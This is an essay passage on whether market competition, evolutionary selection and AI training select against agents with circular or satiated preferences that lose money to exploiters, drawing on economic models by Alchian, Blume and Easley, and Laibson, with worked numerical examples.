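Even a little waste can have a large effect over generations, whether or not the organism minds it. Suppose one strain of bacteria divides every 20 minutes and another, which wastes some of its food, divides every 20.2 minutes. If they start in equal numbers and keep growing at those rates, the first strain outnumbers the second by about 140 to one after ten days.

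### What markets count

The economist Armen Alchian applied similar reasoning to firms in 1950. He argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, regardless of how they reach their decisions. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how economists have used this argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, but Alchian didn't claim that the survivors do so. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A firm that loses money to a pump can therefore survive if its rivals waste just as much.

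Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm maximising expected profits for its owners keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. An agent on a utility plateau that gives away its surplus takes a similar risk, even if it sees no use for the money at the time.

Investment markets also select for growth in wealth share rather than for utility. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, traders follow rules for how much of their wealth to save and how to divide their savings among assets. The rules don't have to come from coherent preferences. A trader whose rule always gives the highest expected growth in wealth share eventually owns everything. A trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience follows such a rule. But a coherent trader with a different utility function can lose out to traders whose rules no coherent preferences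 would produce.

By this standard, the important quantity is the share of an agent's wealth that a pump takes. At $1 a swap, one cycle takes 3% of the model agent's wealth if it has $100 and 0.3% if it has $1,000. These shares differ far less than the utility losses do. If the exploiter charges the reservation price and the felt gain is always 0.01, a cycle takes about 8% of the poorer agent's wealth and 65% of the richer agent's, although both lose the same utility. Even when the felt gain can't exceed the shortfall, the richer agent loses 21% of its wealth in a cycle. A market that selects for wealth can therefore select strongly against an agent whose utility has barely fallen.

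### Whether the models cover satiated traders

Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody follows the winning rule from the 1992 model, the traders who prosper most need not be the ones who predict best. In his model, traders maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs. If some have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only those with correct beliefs survive.

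Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, present a simple model of this kind. A random event, such as a coin toss, repeats every period, and traders can buy assets that pay out only on heads or only on tails. Suppose the coin is fair and one trader knows this, while another always believes that heads has a 60% chance. If both have logarithmic utility, each puts a fraction of its savings on heads equal to the chance it gives to heads. If they also save at the same rate, then after one head and one tail, the accurate trader's wealth has grown relative to the other's by a factor of

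(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 1.04.

Over many tosses, the accurate trader ends up with almost everything.

Under other utility functions, the winner is the trader with the highest survival index,

*s* = ln β − Σ ρ(*x*) ln(ρ(*x*)/ρᵢ(*x*)),

where β is the weight the trader gives to the next period's utility relative to this period's, ρ(*x*) is the true probability of outcome *x*, and ρᵢ(*x*) is the probability the trader gives it. The sum measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. It is zero for the trader who knows the coin is fair and about 0.02 for the other. Traders whose index is below the highest vanish, meaning that their consumption falls toward zero. Patience can make up for error: a mistaken trader with β = 0.99 has an index of about −0.030 and outlasts an accurate trader with β = 0.96, whose index is −0.041.

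The utility function doesn't appear in the index. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extends this kind of result to a much wider class of economies. But all these traders maximise expected utility and differ in their beliefs, so the theorems don't compare coherent agents with incoherent ones. They are more useful for finding out whether satiation affects which traders keep their wealth.

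*The Market Organism* assumes that more consumption always adds to a trader's utility, though by less and less, and that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption falls to zero. A bounded utility function can satisfy these assumptions, such as √*c*/(√*c* + 10), where *c* is consumption, which never reaches 1. The two bounded curves we have used most, 1 − exp(−*c*/100) and *c*/(*c* + 100), don't satisfy the last assumption, because their marginal utility is finite at zero consumption. A losing trader with one of these curves still doesn't seem to survive, since their consumption would eventually reach zero instead of only approaching it.

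A plateau is different because it violates the assumption that more is always better. Suppose 100 units of a good are available each year, and the accurate trader has no use for more than 60. Any efficient allocation can then leave at least 40 units a year for the mistaken trader forever. If the mistaken trader is instead the one who wants only 60, it still loses everything, because the accurate trader always has a use for more. Satiation therefore doesn't protect the satiated trader, though it may benefit its rivals.

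Growth can have a similar effect even without a plateau. The theorem requires a limit on the total amount available, and Blume and Easley note that it may fail if the total grows too quickly. Suppose the accurate and mistaken traders are equally patient, both have the exponential curve, and each starts by consuming $500 a year. They bet on one coin toss a year. If the total stays at $1,000, the mistaken trader's consumption falls by about $1 a year on average, reaching zero after about 490 years. If the total grows by $5 a year, the mistaken trader's consumption rises by about $1.50 a year and never runs out. The accurate trader's consumption rises faster, but that trader is soon so close to its utility bound that it has little reason to outbid the mistaken trader for the rest.

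On the slower curve *c*/(*c* + 100), the mistaken trader runs out either way, after about 235 years with a fixed total and 320 with the growing one. Whether a less successful trader survives therefore depends on how quickly the winner's utility flattens, and we can't infer it from the bound alone. *Market selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2017) gives survival conditions that place few restrictions on endowments or utility functions. It also distinguishes surviving from affecting prices, since a trader can do one without the other.

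These results also depend on complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. When markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs may disappear instead. If optimists push up the price of an asset, accurate traders can best satisfy their own preferences by consuming more now and saving less. The optimists save more and end up with the wealth.

A satiated agent could also get richer while being exploited if it saves enough. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and earns 5% a year. Each year it spends $10, because it wants nothing more, and loses $3 to a pump. After 50 years it has about $8,700. A coherent rival that starts with the same amount, earns the same return and spends half its earnings has about $3,400. The satiated agent keeps this advantage only while the exploiter charges little.

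### When competition protects inconsistent people

A market with many sellers can prevent exploitation without making anyone's preferences more consistent. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who thinks an apple will save their life and values it at $10 million. If many farmers sell apples, the mistake is harmless because the person pays the same price as everyone else. But if the person thinks only one farm's apples will work, and that farm's owner knows this, the owner can charge an enormous price.

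Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a more general result for people whose preferences change over time. The consumers can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but their utility must be time-separable, meaning that it adds up the value of consumption in each period. In a competitive equilibrium, no such consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with.

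Laibson illustrates the difference with a consumer who has 3 units of a good for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Each day, the consumer gives consumption on any later day half the weight of consumption that day, and wrongly expects to stick to the current plan. A single trader can first offer 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 for the original amounts, and the consumer accepts because the two plans seem equally good today. On the second day, the consumer cares more about that day's consumption than planned, and so accepts 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining amounts. The consumer ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day than the original endowment, and the trader has gained about a third of a unit in total.

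If traders compete, the consumer first exchanges the endowment for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and then exchanges the remaining 1.5 and 1.5 for 2 and 1. These trades return the consumer to the starting point without a loss. The market therefore doesn't select against the inconsistency, even though the consumer keeps changing plans.

Some of the theorem's reasoning also applies to cyclic preferences at a single moment, such as those of the candidate in the dean's office, though the theorem itself doesn't cover them. If several deans could offer the same exchanges, they would undercut one another until the price of a swap was close to the cost of arranging it. This would help the richer model agent most, since a lone exploiter can charge it far more. Competition among exploiters therefore weakens selection against incoherent agents, although that selection is stronger when the agents compete with one another.

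Trading costs limit this protection by making Dutch books plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour, according to an earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004). *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces time-separable utility with effective consistency, another condition that stops a consumer with changing tastes from trading their way into poverty.

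Competition also doesn't prevent every bad outcome. Suppose a consumer with the same changing preferences starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. In Laibson's competitive market, the consumer ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so there is no Dutch book, but the consumer's preferences on each of the three days rank the original amounts higher. A process that selects for total resources would not penalise this loss. It would penalise a rich agent for losing money that the agent doesn't miss, so total resources are an unreliable guide to an agent's utility.

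### Whom an exploiter would choose

An exploiter with no competitors has a reason to look for rich victims. Suppose finding an agent's circular preferences takes $50 of research. The model agent with $100 would pay $7.84 in the first cycle at its reservation price, so the exploiter would have to run the pump several times before making a profit. If the agent had $1,000, the first swap alone would cover the cost.

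A richer agent can be pumped even if its felt gain from a swap can't exceed its shortfall from maximum utility. It then loses so little utility that it may not try to stop the pump. An agent with more money than it needs to reach a plateau in utility could be even easier to exploit if it still felt a gain from swaps.

Some evidence suggests that companies take their customers' ability to pay into account. Laibson reports a study by Ru and Schoar of credit card offers mailed to Americans. When states made unemployment insurance more generous, which better protected customers against losses of income, card issuers relied more on hidden and delayed fees. A natural explanation is that such fees are worth more to issuers when customers will probably be able to pay them. But issuers also aimed these offers at less educated customers, and nothing suggests that the customers were close to satiated,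 so the study supports only part of the argument.

Businesses may also prefer their customers to stay inconsistent, which Laibson calls the "curse of education". In his example, a bank account costs $60 a year to run, and half the customers fail to anticipate $40 in extra fees. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $40. Customers who don't expect the fees pay $80, while those who do can avoid them with $5 worth of effort and pay the equivalent of $45. A new bank that charges $60 with no extra fees can't attract either group by explaining its rivals' fees, since customers who understand them do better by staying where they are. Banks therefore have no reason to teach their customers about the fees, even though none makes excess profits.

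An exploiter can similarly have reason to keep a rich agent from noticing that its preferences are cyclic, and to charge it little enough that it survives. The exploiter then protects the agent as a source of income, so selection may work against coherence in this limited sense.

### Selection during training

Developers of AI systems also select, and they can choose what to measure. Bales gives three reasons to expect this process to make AI less exploitable, to the extent that being exploitable makes a system less competent. People will put a lot of work into making AI systems competent. They will keep, deploy and improve the most capable systems and abandon the others. And AI will itself help make later systems more competent, for example by generating training data or finding better training methods.

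Bales thinks this argument has some force but doubts that selection leads to complete immunity to exploitation, since some institutions that face strong competition are exploitable. Company boards often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks Z above X and X above Y, Bob ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and Carol ranks Y above Z and Z above X. Each has consistent preferences, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In principle, someone could charge the company to move from Y to X, from X to Z, and from Z back to Y.

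Democracies can have a similar problem over time. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Yet democracies survive while competing with other countries for economic and military power. Bales infers that in these cases either exploitability does little harm in practice or the benefits of these ways of deciding outweigh the harm.

These examples are reason to doubt that competition always removes inconsistency, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if exploitation were common. On Alchian's account, a company only has to do better than its rivals, and most of those rivals may also have boards that decide by majority vote. A board can recognise a proposal it has just rejected, and governments may take years to complete a full cycle. A machine that trades thousands of times an hour would give an exploiter many more opportunities.

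Bales also questions whether more intelligence leads to more coherence. Researchers have observed that many animals nearly satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, while humans violate them. An intelligent agent can make finer distinctions and have more complicated preferences, which gives it more ways to be inconsistent. Bales regards this argument, like the examples of boards and governments, as suggestive but far from decisive.

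Whether training penalises a system for losing money to a pump depends on how developers score it. Suppose they give a trading system $1,000 and score it by how much it has left. A system that loses $3 to a pump scores lower than one that doesn't, even if it is indifferent to the $3. If any final balance above $900 counts as a pass, both systems pass and training favours neither, because the developers' measure has levelled off, whether or not the system's own utility has.

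Developers currently make most of their changes to AI systems in a training environment, so Bales suggests that we might expect AI to come closest to maximising expected utility in similar situations. A system that never meets an exploiter in training might still learn to avoid money pumps through general skill at managing money. If it doesn't, a high training score won't show that it can be exploited.

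Researchers could test a language model for circular preferences by asking it to choose between many pairs of options and counting how often its choices form a cycle. A low count wouldn't show that exploitation had made the model consistent, because it might have learned consistent answers from ordinary text. A better test would train two copies of the model on the same trading tasks, with exploiters present for only one copy, and then compare their choices among new options. To test for an effect of satiation, researchers could vary whether the exploiters took money the model needed for its goal or money it had to spare, while scoring it on its final balance in both cases. If selection by score matters more, the copies that met exploiters should become more consistent in both cases. If the model's own reasons matter more, the effect should be weaker when the exploiters took spare money.

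### Where selection is weak

Selection puts little pressure on an incoherent agent that has no serious competitors. The economist Stephen Enke made Alchian's argument for firms in active competition and explicitly excluded isolated monopolies. A monopolist can lose money to a pump every year and stay in business because its customers have nowhere else to go. Its owners may not investigate the loss if they are satisfied with the remaining profits.

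A money pump also won't ever bankrupt an agent whose guaranteed income covers the payments. The agent can still become poorer relative to others, but this matters only if they can use their greater wealth to displace it. A legal right to its income, or a guaranteed supply of electricity, might prevent that. An agent with secure wealth doesn't have to be satiated, and may badly want the money it loses even though the losses don't threaten its survival.

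Evolution also needs variation and reproduction. The wasteful bacteria became rarer because a less wasteful strain left more descendants. A single machine that runs for decades without copies or successors has no such rivals. Its operators could still retrain it or switch it off, but they would have to notice the waste and think it worth correcting. If they don't, the machine has only its own reasons to reform, which may be weak if its utility is close to its bound.
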